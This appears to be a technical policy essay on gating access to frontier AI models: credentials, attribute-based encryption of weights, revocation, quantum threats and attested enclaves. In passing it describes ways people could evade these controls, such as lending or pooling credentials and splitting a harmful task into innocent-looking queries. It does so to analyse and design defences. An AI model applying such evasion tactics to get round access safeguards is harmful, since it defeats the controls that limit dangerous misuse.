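6. It checks the signature on the challenge against the public key in the credential. This shows that the sender holds the private key and is not replaying an old presentation.
7. It finds the credential's entry in the current status list. The credential is valid, its tier is high enough and the date falls within the test period, so the policy returns Permit.

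The operator has learned that a tier-3 auditor is asking, and has four hashes that it can't read. Without the random numbers, the operator could hash every name in a staff directory until one matched. The operator's address in the challenge guards against a dishonest operator forwarding the auditor's presentation to another operator and getting in as the auditor.

An auditor can present a signed credential without revealing their name, but the credential's signed list and public key are the same each time. An operator can therefore recognise a returning auditor, and two operators can match their records to find that they dealt with the same one. The issuer can reduce this tracking by giving each auditor a batch of single-use credentials, each with a new key and new random numbers. The issuer could still help an operator identify an auditor by looking up who received a particular credential.

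An anonymous credential closes that gap. Instead of the signed list, the holder sends a zero-knowledge proof that they have a valid signature from the institute on a tier of at least 3, which reveals nothing else. Proofs from the same holder look unrelated, even if the issuer and the operator pool their records. Revealing the credential's position in the status list would identify the holder, so they must also prove in zero knowledge that the credential has not been revoked. This takes more computing and more complicated software than checking a few hashes.

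Even a perfect proof doesn't hide a person who is the only one to fit the description. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *QAE-BAC*, studied this problem for access control on blockchains, where everyone can see the requests. They measure anonymity as

*H* = −Σ *P*(*s*) log<sub>2</sub> *P*(*s*)

where *P*(*s*) is the probability, in an observer's eyes, that person *s* sent the request. If 64 people hold a tier-3 accreditation and all are equally likely, *H* is 6 bits. If the policy also asks for a field and only four of them work in it, *H* falls to 2 bits. If it asks for a country as well and one person remains, *H* is 0 and the operator knows who is asking. Zero-knowledge proofs hide the values of attributes, but the pattern of requests can still give a person away over time. A policy should therefore ask for as few attributes as it can. Anonymity is also worth more to one biologist among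 thousands than to an auditor, since the operator usually knows which few institutes are testing its model.

The European Union is trying to bring selective disclosure into everyday use. By 24 December 2026, each member state must offer residents a digital identity wallet, an app that can hold professional certificates as well as identity documents. In October, El Español's *La cartera de identidad digital europea no llegará por Navidad* (2026) reported that only Italy, Greece and Denmark considered themselves ready. By December, a Latvian official was predicting that practically no country would meet the deadline, according to Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026). Biometric Update's *EUDI Wallets on track for uneven launch and hesitant relying parties* reports that companies not registered in a member state can't sign up to request credentials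 from the wallets. An American developer would presumably have to sign up through a European subsidiary.

### Several issuers

If one body issues every accreditation, one bribed official can give the wrong person access everywhere. A policy can reduce this risk by requiring credentials from two independent issuers. It can instead accept a credential from either issuer, which protects honest requesters when one is slow, biased or offline.

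Suppose each issuer wrongly certifies 1% of unqualified applicants and wrongly rejects 5% of qualified ones, and that issuers make these errors independently. One of the two policies then accepts fewer unqualified applicants but rejects more qualified ones, and the other does the reverse.

| Policy | Unqualified applicants who get in | Qualified applicants shut out |
|---|---|---|
| One issuer | 1% | 5% |
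| Both issuers required | 0.01% | 9.75% |
| Either issuer accepted | 1.99% | 0.25% |

The figures in the table are invented. In practice, the mistakes are often related. Anthropic and OpenAI both use Persona to check identity documents, and a forged passport that gets past Persona for one developer will probably get past it for the other. Two approvals would therefore add much less protection than in the table.

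Issuers also differ in their standards. One country's institute may inspect a laboratory before accrediting it to tier 3, while another's only reviews an application form. If the policy accepts both, unqualified applicants will go to the second. Somebody has to compare the standards and keep a list of acceptable issuers, but it should not be the operator, which could add an issuer it secretly controls and supply genuine-looking credentials to anyone it wished to serve.

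A bribed or coerced issuer is hard to catch because its false credentials carry a valid signature. A similar problem arose on the web in 2011, when intruders broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch company that vouched for the identity of websites, and issued themselves a certificate for Google. Browser makers then rejected all of DigiNotar's certificates, including those of honest customers. An AI policy that depended on one accreditation body would face the same choice after a breach: reject every credential the body had issued, or risk accepting false ones.

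Governments can also act as issuers, and they answer to few people when they do so informally. On the day Commerce exempted its list of organisations from the Mythos 5 controls, OpenAI released its new model GPT-5.6 Sol only to partners the Trump administration had approved. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026) reports that there were about 20 partners and that OpenAI didn't name them. OpenAI objected to such a process becoming the long-term default. If an issuer doesn't publish its criteria, outsiders can't tell whether a company lacks a credential because it is unsafe or because it is out of favour. Adding a second issuer doesn't solve this, because the policy still requires the government's approval.

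Requesters can also collude by pooling their credentials. If a policy requires both a biosafety certificate and a cybersecurity licence, two people who each hold one might present them as if both belonged to the same person. The decision point can prevent this by checking that both credentials carry the same public key or, if the credentials are anonymous, by requiring a proof that both contain the same secret.

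### Lent credentials and shared accounts

A holder may also lend a credential, for money or as a favour. OpenAI has made this somewhat harder in its Trusted Access for Cyber programme. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, since 1 September 2026 individual members have had to log in with a key held on a physical device. Those without one revert to standard access. The identity check on joining links the account to a person, and the device then protects the account, because an attacker who tricks a member into revealing a password doesn't get the key. But a member can still hand the device to a friend, or log in and let the friend type.

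Operators catch some credential lending by noticing odd behaviour, such as one account in use on two continents. Fully anonymous credentials would remove that evidence. As a compromise, the holder's app can derive a pseudonym from a secret in the credential and the operator's address. The pseudonym stays the same each time the holder returns to that operator, so the operator can count how many restricted topics the person has touched and block them if they misbehave. Operators can't match pseudonyms with each other, because each sees a different one. An operator would also have the history it needs to spot a harmful task split into innocent-looking questions, at least while the attacker stays with that operator and one credential.

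Company accounts are a bigger gap because the operator can see which company sent a request but not which person is behind it. A company may use one API key, a password for programs, to build the model into tools used by thousands of employees, contractors and customers. After the June order, lawyers writing in the National Law Review warned companies that the order could cover this indirect use. They advised companies to look for internal tools and automated agents that passed requests to the two models, and to find out which foreign nationals could use them.

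The operator can either make the company responsible for checking its own users or require a credential from the end user with each request. The first option takes few resources but adds another party to trust. *Private, Verifiable, and Auditable AI Systems* (South, 2025) proposes a version of the second for AI agents. It extends existing login protocols so that a user can grant an agent specific, limited permissions and others can check what the agent may do and on whose behalf. Neither approach stops a qualified person from copying an answer into an email. R Street makes the same point about the June order, under which an American could have queried Fable 5 and forwarded the result to anyone.

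In November 2026 Commerce tried to check customers further down the supply chain with a rule on renting out advanced chips. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will provide a large amount of remote computing power to entities in, headquartered in or owned from China and certain other countries. Suppliers must ask whether a foreign data centre's customers are among these entities, and a refusal to answer counts as a warning sign. Headquarters and ownership are easier to investigate than the nationality of every user, because companies leave records in business registers, but a determined customer can still disguise them with a shell company.

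### The dispute over identity checks

Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says the company verifies identities to prevent abuse, enforce its usage policies and meet legal obligations. A banned user can open another account with a new email address in minutes, but getting a second passport is much harder. As Wybitul argued, identity checks can also widen access to material that models would otherwise refuse to give anyone.

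Critics have focused on how much data the checks collect and who holds it. A user must photograph a physical government document and may have to take a live selfie. Persona stores the images, and Anthropic can view them when necessary, for instance to review an appeal. Gizmodo reports that researchers found Persona checking users' biometric data against government watchlists, and that the chat service Discord then dropped plans to use Persona. Anthropic replies that the checks affect a small subset of users, that it doesn't train models on the data and that its contract limits what Persona may do with the data, but users can't verify these claims.

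Identity documents become more sensitive when combined with what people type. Anthropic keeps customer data from Fable 5 for 30 days to study attempts to get around the safeguards. If an account belongs to a verified person, a month of medical or legal questions may be traceable to a name. The newsletter writer privacypointers, in *The Fable 5 Shutdown*, expects that rules based on nationality could also lead providers to collect passports or citizenship papers.

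Selective disclosure answers a large part of this objection, because an operator that never receives a name can't leak it. But in June 2026 Anthropic's checks did not accept digital or mobile IDs, so a user with a privacy-protecting wallet still had to photograph a whole identity document. Anonymity also makes it harder for police to identify someone who uses the model's exploit code to attack a hospital. An issuer could keep the means to identify holders under a court order, but a corrupt or coerced issuer could then identify them without one.

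Better cryptography doesn't help people who can't get a credential. A skilled amateur has no institution to vouch for them, and some people live in countries whose issuers nobody recognises. EU law makes its digital identity wallet voluntary and forbids disadvantaging people who decline it. A developer can similarly limit the harm by leaving ordinary use open to people without credentials. The June order instead cut off hundreds of millions of people from a general-purpose model because of a concern about its cybersecurity capabilities.

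### When the operator ignores a valid credential

The operator can turn the auditor away even if the institute is honest, the status list is current and the auditor's proof is valid. The auditor can still use the credential and a dated status list to convince a court or a regulator that they qualified that day. If the operator signed its challenge, the auditor can also prove that the operator answered the request. This evidence doesn't give the auditor immediate access to the model, but it may help them win a dispute months later.

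The opposite abuse, serving an excluded customer, leaves even less evidence. The operator can skip the check, so it needs no forged credential or corrupt issuer.

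## Encrypting weights so that only qualified parties can decrypt them

An operator can skip a credential check because it has readable weights on its machines. If the developer encrypts the weights before handing them over, a company that only stores the file can't open it. Attribute-based encryption (ABE) lets the developer do this without naming the recipients. In the form that best suits weights, the encrypted file carries a policy, each party's private key carries that party's attributes, and a key can decrypt the file only if its attributes satisfy the policy.

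*Ciphertext-Policy Attribute-Based Encryption* (Bethencourt, Sahai and Waters, 2007) gave the first scheme of this kind. Until then, a data owner who wanted to enforce such rules needed a trusted server to store the data and check everyone who requested it. Organisations were copying data to more and more servers, and a break-in at any one of them could expose it.

ABE is too slow to encrypt the weights directly. A model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. Instead, the developer encrypts the weights once with a random symmetric key *K*, and uses ABE only to encrypt, or "wrap", *K*, which is about 32 bytes long. *Anonymous Authentication Using Attribute-Based Encryption* (Oualha, 2025) describes this hybrid approach as common practice. To admit another class of recipients, the developer wraps *K* again under another policy, without re-encrypting the weights.

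### Splitting a secret into shares

ABE builds on secret sharing, which Adi Shamir published in 1979. Suppose the secret is 5 and any two of three people should be able to recover it. The dealer picks a random slope, say 3, and draws the line *f*(*x*) = 5 + 3*x*. All arithmetic is modulo 17, so each result is replaced by its remainder after division by 17. The three people receive the shares *f*(1) = 8, *f*(2) = 11 and *f*(3) = 14.

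Two points fix a line, so any two people can work out *f*(0), the secret:

- Shares 1 and 2 give 2 × 8 − 11 = 5.
- Shares 2 and 3 give 3 × 11 − 2 × 14 = 5.
- Shares 1 and 3 give (3 × 8 − 14) / 2 = 5.

One person alone learns nothing about the secret. The holder of share 8 knows that the secret plus the slope equals 8 modulo 17, but each secret from 0 to 16 fits exactly one slope. A secret of 0 needs slope 8, and a secret of 9 needs slope 16. All 17 secrets remain equally likely, and no amount of computing power changes that. Real systems replace 17 with a prime dozens of digits long, which makes guessing the secret impractical.

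If recovery should take *t* shares, the dealer uses a polynomial of degree *t* − 1, such as a parabola for three. A group *S* of *t* people then recovers the secret with Lagrange's formula:

*f*(0) = Σ<sub>*i*∈*S*</sub> *f*(*i*) · Π<sub>*j*∈*S*, *j*≠*i*</sub> *j* / (*j* − *i*)

For shares 1 and 2, the multipliers are 2 and −1, as in the first line of the list.

### Turning a policy into a tree of shares

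A policy made of ANDs and ORs becomes a tree in which each gate splits its secret among its branches. An AND gate with two branches requires both shares, so it uses a line, which two points determine. An OR gate requires only one share, so it uses a constant (a polynomial of degree 0), and every branch receives the secret itself. A "2 of 3" gate also uses a line and gives each of its three branches a different point on it.

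Suppose a developer wants to let licensed organisations hold model M's weights, provided they are government laboratories or have a highly secure site. With the numbers from the previous example, the tree looks like this:

```
AND   secret 5, split into 8 and 11
 |
 +-- licensed_for_M              share 8
 |
 +-- OR   secret 11
      |
      +-- government_laboratory  share 11
      |
      +-- security = high        share 11
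```

A licensed laboratory can combine the shares 8 and 11 to recover the secret, 5. An unlicensed government laboratory with a highly secure site has the share 11 twice, which is still only one point on the line, so it learns nothing about the secret.

To handle numerical conditions, Bethencourt and colleagues write each number in binary and treat every digit as a separate attribute. With three binary digits, "tier at least 3" becomes "the first digit is 1, or the second and third are both 1". A comparison with an *n*-digit binary number takes at most *n* gates.

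Prohibitions are harder to express because, in a tree of ANDs and ORs, an extra attribute can widen access but never narrow it. A key marked "suspended" still decrypts whatever it could before. Bethencourt and colleagues suggest adding an explicit attribute for the absence of each attribute, which doubles the number of attributes. *Portunus* (Ladd, Verma and colleagues, 2023) uses a later scheme that supports NOT directly. There, a key satisfies "country: not Japan" only if it contains a country other than Japan. If a missing attribute were enough, then whenever the authority introduced a new kind of attribute, every older key would satisfy all prohibitions that mentioned it. OASIS warns of the same danger in ordinary policies that deny access.

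### The 2007 scheme step by step

So far the shares are plain numbers, and anyone who received them could pass them on. The 2007 scheme hides them in exponents. It uses a group, a set of elements that can be multiplied together, built from points on an elliptic curve. Given a fixed element *g* and a number *a*, anyone can compute *g<sup>a</sup>*, but nobody knows a practical way for an ordinary computer to recover *a* from *g<sup>a</sup>* when the group is large and well chosen.

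A pairing *e* takes two such elements and multiplies their hidden exponents:

*e*(*g<sup>a</sup>*, *g<sup>b</sup>*) = *e*(*g*, *g*)<sup>*ab*</sup>

A pairing lets a user multiply a number hidden in a private key by one hidden in an encrypted file, without learning either. The result lies in a different group, so nobody can feed it back into the pairing to multiply again.

**Setup.** An authority picks two random numbers, *α* and *β*. It publishes *g*, *h* = *g<sup>β</sup>* and *e*(*g*, *g*)*<sup>α</sup>*, and keeps *β* and *g<sup>α</sup>* as the master key.

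**Key generation.** A laboratory asks for a key. The authority checks the laboratory's attributes, for instance through signed credentials. It then picks a random number *r* for this laboratory and another random number *r<sub>j</sub>* for each attribute *j*, and hands over

*D* = *g*<sup>(*α*+*r*)/*β*</sup>

and, for each attribute,

*D<sub>j</sub>* = *g<sup>r</sup>* · *H*(*j*)<sup>*r<sub>j</sub>*</sup> and *D′<sub>j</sub>* = *g*<sup>*r<sub>j</sub>*</sup>

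where *H* is a hash function that turns the attribute's name into a group element.

**Encryption.** The developer needs only the published values. It picks a random secret *s* and splits it down the policy tree, so that each leaf *y* receives a share *q<sub>y</sub>*. The encrypted file then contains the tree, in readable form, together with

*C̃* = *K* · *e*(*g*, *g*)<sup>*αs*</sup> and *C* = *h<sup>s</sup>*

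and, for each leaf *y* with attribute *j*,

*C<sub>y</sub>* = *g*<sup>*q<sub>y</sub>*</sup> and *C′<sub>y</sub>* = *H*(*j*)<sup>*q<sub>y</sub>*</sup>.

The factor *e*(*g*, *g*)<sup>*αs*</sup> masks the symmetric key *K*. Oualha describes a version in which the mask itself is the symmetric key, which saves a multiplication.

**Decryption.** For each leaf whose attribute it holds, the laboratory computes

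*e*(*D<sub>j</sub>*, *C<sub>y</sub>*) / *e*(*D′<sub>j</sub>*, *C′<sub>y</sub>*) = *e*(*g*, *g*)<sup>*r·q<sub>y</sub>*</sup>.

The terms with *H*(*j*) cancel, but only if the attribute in the key matches the one on the leaf. The laboratory then applies Shamir's recovery to the exponents. With shares 8 and 11, it squares the first result and divides by the second, which gives *e*(*g*, *g*)<sup>(2×8−11)*r*</sup> = *e*(*g*, *g*)<sup>5*r*</sup>. Since 5 is the secret *s*, the laboratory now has *e*(*g*, *g*)<sup>*rs*</sup>. It also pairs *C* with *D*:

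*e*(*g<sup>βs</sup>*, *g*<sup>(*α*+*r*)/*β*</sup>) = *e*(*g*, *g*)<sup>*αs*</sup> · *e*(*g*, *g*)<sup>*rs*</sup>

Dividing this by *e*(*g*, *g*)<sup>*rs*</sup> leaves the mask, and dividing *C̃* by the mask gives *K*. The laboratory never learns *s* or *r*.

### Why two users can't pool their keys

Suppose a licensed company without a secure site colludes with an unlicensed government laboratory, and together they have every attribute the policy requires. The company can compute *e*(*g*, *g*)<sup>8*r*</sup> and the laboratory *e*(*g*, *g*)<sup>11*r′*</sup>, but the authority chose *r* and *r′* independently. Squaring the company's value and dividing by the laboratory's now gives the exponent 16*r* − 11*r′*. They would need 5*r* to use the company's *D*, or 5*r′* to use the laboratory's, and they know neither *r* nor *r′*.

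Cryptographers call this collusion resistance, and Bethencourt and colleagues consider it essential to any ABE scheme. In the previous section's credential checks, the decision point had to confirm that two credentials belonged to the same person. Here the encryption itself ensures this, provided the authority gives each person a single key with all of their attributes. Collusion resistance doesn't stop a qualified party from decrypting *K* and sending it to someone who isn't qualified.

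The 2007 security proof covers only attackers who don't exploit how the group's elements are written down, a limitation Bethencourt and colleagues acknowledged. The scheme in Portunus has a proof under more standard assumptions, which is one reason Ladd and colleagues chose it.

### Putting the policy in the key

*Attribute-Based Encryption for Fine-Grained Access Control of Encrypted Data* (Goyal, Pandey and colleagues, 2006) describes key-policy ABE, in which the file carries attributes and the private key carries the policy. A developer would label its file "developer: X, tier: 3", and an institute might hold a key for "tier at most 3, and developer X or Y".

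With key-policy ABE, the developer controls access only through the labels it chooses. Bethencourt and colleagues point out that the developer must trust the key issuer to give the right keys to the right people. Key-policy ABE could suit a regulator that licenses institutes to examine whole classes of models from many developers. A developer that wants to set its own conditions for each model needs ciphertext-policy ABE.

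### What it costs

Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, runs one of the largest ABE systems. It needs its customers' private keys in its data centres, but some customers want their keys kept within a particular region, such as the European Union. Its system, Portunus, encrypts these keys under policies such as "country: US or region: EU" and copies the encrypted keys to all of Cloudflare's more than 400 data centres. A server that can't decrypt a key forwards the visitor's request to the nearest one that can. Portunus handles millions of requests per second, partly because servers keep keys in memory after decrypting them. However, Cloudflare is its own key authority, so Portunus shows that ABE works at scale but doesn't show that it can restrain a dishonest operator.

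Cloudflare's *Inside Geo Key Manager v2* (2023) compares laptop timings for attribute-based encryption (ABE) with those for two ordinary public-key methods, RSA-2048 and X25519. The ABE timings are for 50 attributes, more than most applications need.

| | ABE | RSA-2048 | X25519 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating keys | 1,796 ms | 117 ms | 0.045 ms |
| Encrypting 23 bytes | 704 ms | 0.043 ms | 0.093 ms |
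| Decrypting 23 bytes | 62.4 ms | 1.26 ms | 0.046 ms |
| Bytes added to a 23-byte message | 19,419 | 233 | 48 |

Recent research prototypes are in the same range. *ABEAT* (2026), a scheme for group messages, encrypts a message for 20 recipients in 67 milliseconds and for 100 recipients in 210 milliseconds. Decryption takes about 35 milliseconds. *Fast Revocable Attribute-Based Encryption with Data Integrity for Internet of Things* (2025) describes a scheme that decrypts with only three pairings. *From See to Shield* (Akcay, Rao and colleagues, 2025) uses hybrid ABE to hide sensitive parts of photographs. In the worst case, encryption took about 11 seconds and decryption less than one second.

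These overheads are negligible for weights, since a developer wraps *K* only once per policy and 19 kilobytes is tiny compared with a terabyte. But having so few keys and recipients also weakens the case for ABE. Cloudflare rejected the simpler method of encrypting each customer's key separately for every permitted data centre because, with 200 European data centres, it would have needed 200 times the storage. A developer has one *K* per model and perhaps a few dozen qualified recipients, so it could wrap *K* separately for each recipient with ordinary public-key encryption and need only a few kilobytes. ABE is worth the added complexity mainly if the developer doesn't know the recipients in advance, or if outside bodies should decide who qualifies.

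### The authority can decrypt everything

The authority can recover *K* without satisfying any policy. It can raise *C* = *g<sup>βs</sup>* to the power 1/*β* to get *g<sup>s</sup>*, then pair that with *g<sup>α</sup>* from its master key to get *e*(*g*, *g*)<sup>*αs*</sup>, the mask on *K*. Cryptographers call this ability key escrow. Anyone who steals the master key can do the same for every file encrypted under it, including files encrypted years before the theft. Hohenberger, Lu and colleagues, in *Registered Attribute-Based Encryption*, describe key escrow and the risk of such a theft as a common obstacle to deploying ABE.

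How much this matters depends on who the authority is. If the developer is the authority, it gains no new access because it already has the weights, but it can issue a key to anyone, including a company that a regulator has excluded. If a regulator is the authority for several developers, one corrupt official or intruder could decrypt all their models.

Multi-authority ABE divides the power to issue keys. In 2007 Melissa Chase published a scheme in which separate authorities each manage their own attributes. For example, a safety institute could issue keys for accreditation, and a security agency could issue keys for secure sites. Collusion was hard to prevent because authorities that choose their random numbers separately can't give one person's keys a common *r*. Chase's scheme solved this with a central authority, but that authority could still decrypt everything.

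Allison Lewko and Brent Waters removed the central authority in 2011. In their scheme, each authority derives the blinding from a hash of the recipient's unique identifier, so they all get the same value without communicating. The encrypted file contains shares of *s*, along with shares of zero that are attached to the blinding. The blinding cancels out only if all the keys were issued for the same identifier.

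If separate bodies issue the keys for accreditation and for a secure site, a policy that requires both holds unless both bodies are corrupt or compromised, as with credentials from two issuers. Hohenberger and colleagues observe that somebody other than the recipient still issues the keys, and that confidentiality fails once enough issuers are corrupt or compromised. Splitting a single master key among several parties leaves the same weakness.

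Registered ABE does not need a key issuer. Each recipient generates a private key on its own machine and never reveals it. The recipient registers the matching public key and its own attributes with a curator, who combines all the registered public keys into one short master public key. The developer encrypts with that master key as in ordinary ABE. To decrypt, a recipient combines its private key with a "helper key" that anyone can compute from public data. The curator holds no secrets that an intruder could steal.

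The master public key changes with each registration, but recipients rarely need new helper keys. In a system for up to 1,024 recipients, the curator runs 11 copies of the scheme, with 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 1,024 places. Whenever a copy fills up, the curator moves everyone from the smaller copies into it, freeing those copies for new recipients. Each recipient moves at most 11 times and so needs at most 11 helper keys. However, the developer must encrypt *K* for each of the 11 copies.

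Encrypted messages in earlier schemes for registered keys were impractically large. Hohenberger and colleagues cite an estimate of 4.5 terabytes for a single message in a system with 2 billion users. Their own scheme encrypts and decrypts about as fast as ordinary ABE, but it needs a file of public parameters that grows with the square of the maximum number of users. Stracovsky, Waters and Wu, in *Pairing-Based Registered ABE for Boolean Formulas with a Linear-Size CRS*, have since reduced this to linear growth. With a few hundred possible recipients of frontier weights, either scheme would probably be practical.

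Registered ABE still leaves two parties to trust. Someone must generate the public parameters once and destroy the random numbers behind them, although several parties can do this jointly. The curator must also check attributes honestly, since a corrupt curator could register its own key as an accredited laboratory's. Because the curator follows a fixed procedure, auditors can recompute the master public key from the list of registrations and look for false entries. They must find any false entry before the developer encrypts the weights, because afterwards the corrupt curator can decrypt them.

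Unlike ordinary ABE, registered ABE doesn't let newcomers open older files, because the master key didn't include their keys when the files were encrypted. The developer must therefore wrap *K* again for each newly accredited laboratory, which takes little computing but loses some of the convenience that makes ABE appealing.

One curator also can't easily vouch for attributes that belong to several organisations. *Multi-Authority Registered Attribute-Based Encryption* (Lu, Waters and Wu, 2025) therefore combines the two approaches, so that several curators can each manage their own attributes. Its version for an unlimited number of users depends on program obfuscation, which nobody can yet run at a useful size.

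### Why revocation comes too late

The worked policy for model M compared an accreditation's expiry date with today's date. ABE can't do that, because decryption is a calculation on the recipient's own machine that doesn't depend on the current date. A key can contain an expiry date, but the policy compares it with a date that the developer fixed when encrypting the file. If the developer encrypts the file in March 2027 and requires an expiry date of March 2027 or later, a key that expires in June 2027 will still open it in 2030.

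Expiry dates therefore protect only files that the developer encrypts after a key has expired. They take little computing, and in *ABEAT* a timestamp attribute added almost nothing to encryption time. *Multiparty Authorization for Secure Data Storage in Cloud Environments* (Paul and Sinha, 2025) describes the usual remedy for older files. The data owner has to issue new keys and encrypt the data again, because revoked users keep their old keys.

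Wrapping *K* under a stricter policy isn't enough to revoke access to the weights, because a recipient who has already unwrapped *K* may have saved it. The developer has to choose a new *K*, encrypt the whole terabyte again and replace every stored copy. Even then, a recipient who saved both the old *K* and the old encrypted file can still decrypt the weights.

Re-encrypting the weights does not affect a copy that the recipient has already decrypted. Cloudflare can recover from a similar breach because a website whose key has leaked can switch to a new one, and the old key soon becomes useless to a thief. A developer can train a new model, but the old weights still work as well as before.

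### Quantum computers and the new lattice results

All the pairing schemes depend on the difficulty of finding a hidden exponent. A large enough quantum computer could find it with Shor's 1994 algorithm. It could compute *β* and *α* from the published *g<sup>β</sup>* and *e*(*g*, *g*)*<sup>α</sup>*, and so rebuild the authority's master key.

No existing quantum computer is large enough to break this encryption, but an intruder can copy encrypted weights today and decrypt them once one is. Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography* describes the same risk for identity data. By the time such a machine exists, today's frontier models will be outdated as products, but the information they contain about building weapons may still be dangerous.

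The wait may also be getting shorter. Infosecurity Magazine's *Experts Urge Firms to Continue PQC Transition Amid Anthropic Rumors* reports on a paper of 23 November 2026 that used AI to make a quantum attack on RSA-2048 more efficient. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that US agencies said on 2 December that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use, though the agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. Those discoveries are unpublished, so outsiders can't tell whether they affect pairings.

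The main alternative to pairings is lattice cryptography, which most often relies on a problem called learning with errors (LWE). An attacker sees a long list of equations in hundreds of unknowns, modulo some number, and each equation is off by a small random error. School algebra could solve the equations without the errors, but nobody knows an efficient method for solving them with the errors, even on a quantum computer.

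In plain LWE the coefficients are random, so cryptographers call the underlying lattices unstructured. Ring-LWE and Module-LWE are structured versions, in which a few coefficients determine all the others by a fixed pattern. The pattern makes keys much smaller and calculations faster, but an attacker might be able to exploit it.

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published an attack on lattice cryptography that an unreleased Claude model had found. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) describes it as a quantum algorithm for certain structured problems, including some versions of Ring-LWE and Module-LWE. For structures of size *n* with a fixed number of components, its running time is *n*<sup>O(log *n*)</sup>, which for large *n* grows far more slowly than that of earlier attacks. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces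 Case for Post-Quantum Migration* describes the group as a panel of 21 independent cryptographers.

The attack is far too slow to be practical at the sizes in use. The group estimates that even 2<sup>1000</sup> quantum operations would fall far short of breaking the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the US standards for key exchange and signatures based on structured lattices, but it expects the attack to improve. Three days later, NIST (2026) said that it remained confident in its post-quantum standards and urged organisations to adopt them faster. That assurance doesn't cover ABE, which is not among those standards.

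Whether the attack applies to ABE depends on the scheme. The standard lattice-based schemes, such as Gorbunov, Vaikuntanathan and Wee's from 2013, rely on plain LWE, a problem on unstructured lattices. Anthropic found no better attack on these lattices, quantum or otherwise, and the review group considers this meaningful evidence for their security. Other results in the same release strengthen the theory behind them. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) reports that Anthropic now has more confidence in unstructured lattices and less long-term confidence in structured ones.

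Plain LWE makes ABE keys and encrypted files very large, so programmers who build lattice-based ABE often use Ring-LWE, which belongs to the family that the attack targets. These versions may also be more exposed than ML-KEM, which keeps *n* at 256 and gains security by adding components. Ring-LWE has only one component, so designers have to increase *n* instead. This also increases the new algorithm's advantage. The review group estimated the resources needed for an attack only on ML-KEM and ML-DSA, so the resources needed to attack a ring-based ABE scheme remain an open question. For now, a developer that wants quantum-resistant ABE should prefer plain LWE and accept the size, which matters less when ABE protects only *K*.

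The review group also encourages combining schemes with different mathematical foundations. A developer that knows its recipients could split *K* into two parts, then wrap one with pairing-based ABE and the other with ML-KEM for each recipient. An attacker would then have to break both schemes.

### Nothing binds the recipient after decryption

ABE controls who can decrypt the weights, but not what they do with them afterward. It prevents a storage company or an intruder without a suitable key from copying the weights (abuse 5). But an operator has to decrypt the weights to run the model on ordinary hardware, and can then commit all six abuses. A developer can reduce this risk by releasing *K* only to an enclave, and not to the company that owns the machine.

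Functional encryption would in principle keep the weights hidden even while the model runs. Each private key is tied to one computation, and its holder learns the result of that computation and nothing else about the encrypted data. A developer could encrypt the weights and issue a key for "answer this prompt", and the operator would get the answer without ever having readable weights. But the efficient schemes handle only simple calculations, such as weighted sums of encrypted numbers, while a trillion-parameter model that uses all its parameters performs about two trillion arithmetic operations, in many successive layers, for every word or part of a word it writes.

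Program obfuscation would go further. It rewrites a program so that anyone can run it without being able to work out what is inside. A developer could obfuscate a single program containing both the weights and the credential check, and the operator could not remove the check. The operator could still give the program an old revocation list, because the program cannot determine the date on its own.

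Researchers have proved that perfect obfuscation is impossible for some programs. A weaker form, indistinguishability obfuscation, guarantees only that nobody can tell which of two equally long programs with identical behaviour was obfuscated. Hohenberger and colleagues use it to build a version of registered ABE with no limit on the number of users, which they present mainly as proof that such a scheme can exist. The program they obfuscate only checks a registration, a policy and a private key, which takes a tiny fraction of the computation needed to run a frontier model.

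## Running the policy inside attested hardware

In an enclave, a machine can decrypt and use a model's weights while the machine's owner can't read them. If the developer also puts the decision point and the enforcement point in the enclave, the policy can govern every use of the model there, as well as the delivery of the weights.

### Isolation and measurement

Early enclaves held one small, specially written program. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, explains that newer Intel and AMD processors can isolate a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, so ordinary software can run inside it almost unchanged. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's data before sending it to main memory. The hypervisor, the program that divides a physical machine among several virtual ones, still allocates the memory but can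 read only encrypted data.

Large models run mainly on GPUs, so the isolation has to cover them too. In NVIDIA's confidential-computing mode, the processor and the GPU encrypt everything that passes between them. The weights are readable only inside the processor, the GPU and the GPU's attached memory.

The hardware also has to show outsiders what is running inside. As the virtual machine starts, the hardware hashes each component and adds the hash to a running total called a measurement:

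*R<sub>i</sub>* = *H*(*R*<sub>*i*−1</sub> ∥ *H*(*c<sub>i</sub>*))

Here *c<sub>i</sub>* is the *i*-th component, such as the operating system or the decision point, *H* is a hash function, and ∥ joins two values end to end. Software can add to the measurement but can't set it to a chosen value. If an operator deleted the worked policy's rule 5, which bars suspended accounts, the hash of the policy file would change, and so would the final measurement.

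The hardware then produces an attestation, which is a report of the measurement signed with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, the company fuses a private signing key into each Blackwell GPU during production, and no software on the machine can read it.

### From encrypted weights to an answer

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) and NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* describe much the same procedure for loading a protected model. Neither includes an attribute-based policy, but a developer could add one to the measured code. The steps for model M from the worked policy would be as follows.

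1. The developer encrypts M's weights with a key *K* and sends them to the operator, which can keep the file on ordinary disks.
2. The operator starts a virtual machine from an approved image. The image contains the program that runs the model, the decision point, the enforcement point and the policy. The hardware measures all of them.
3. A verifier outside the enclave sends a fresh random number. The enclave creates a temporary key pair, and the processor signs a report containing the measurement, the random number and the new public key. The GPU supplies a signed report of its own.
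4. The verifier checks the signatures against the manufacturers' certificates and compares the measurements with a list of approved values. It rejects old reports, unexpected code or firmware, and machines with security features switched off.
5. A key server encrypts *K* with the enclave's public key and sends it over the operator's network. The operator can't open the message.
6. The enclave decrypts the weights in protected memory and checks that their hash is the one the developer published for M.
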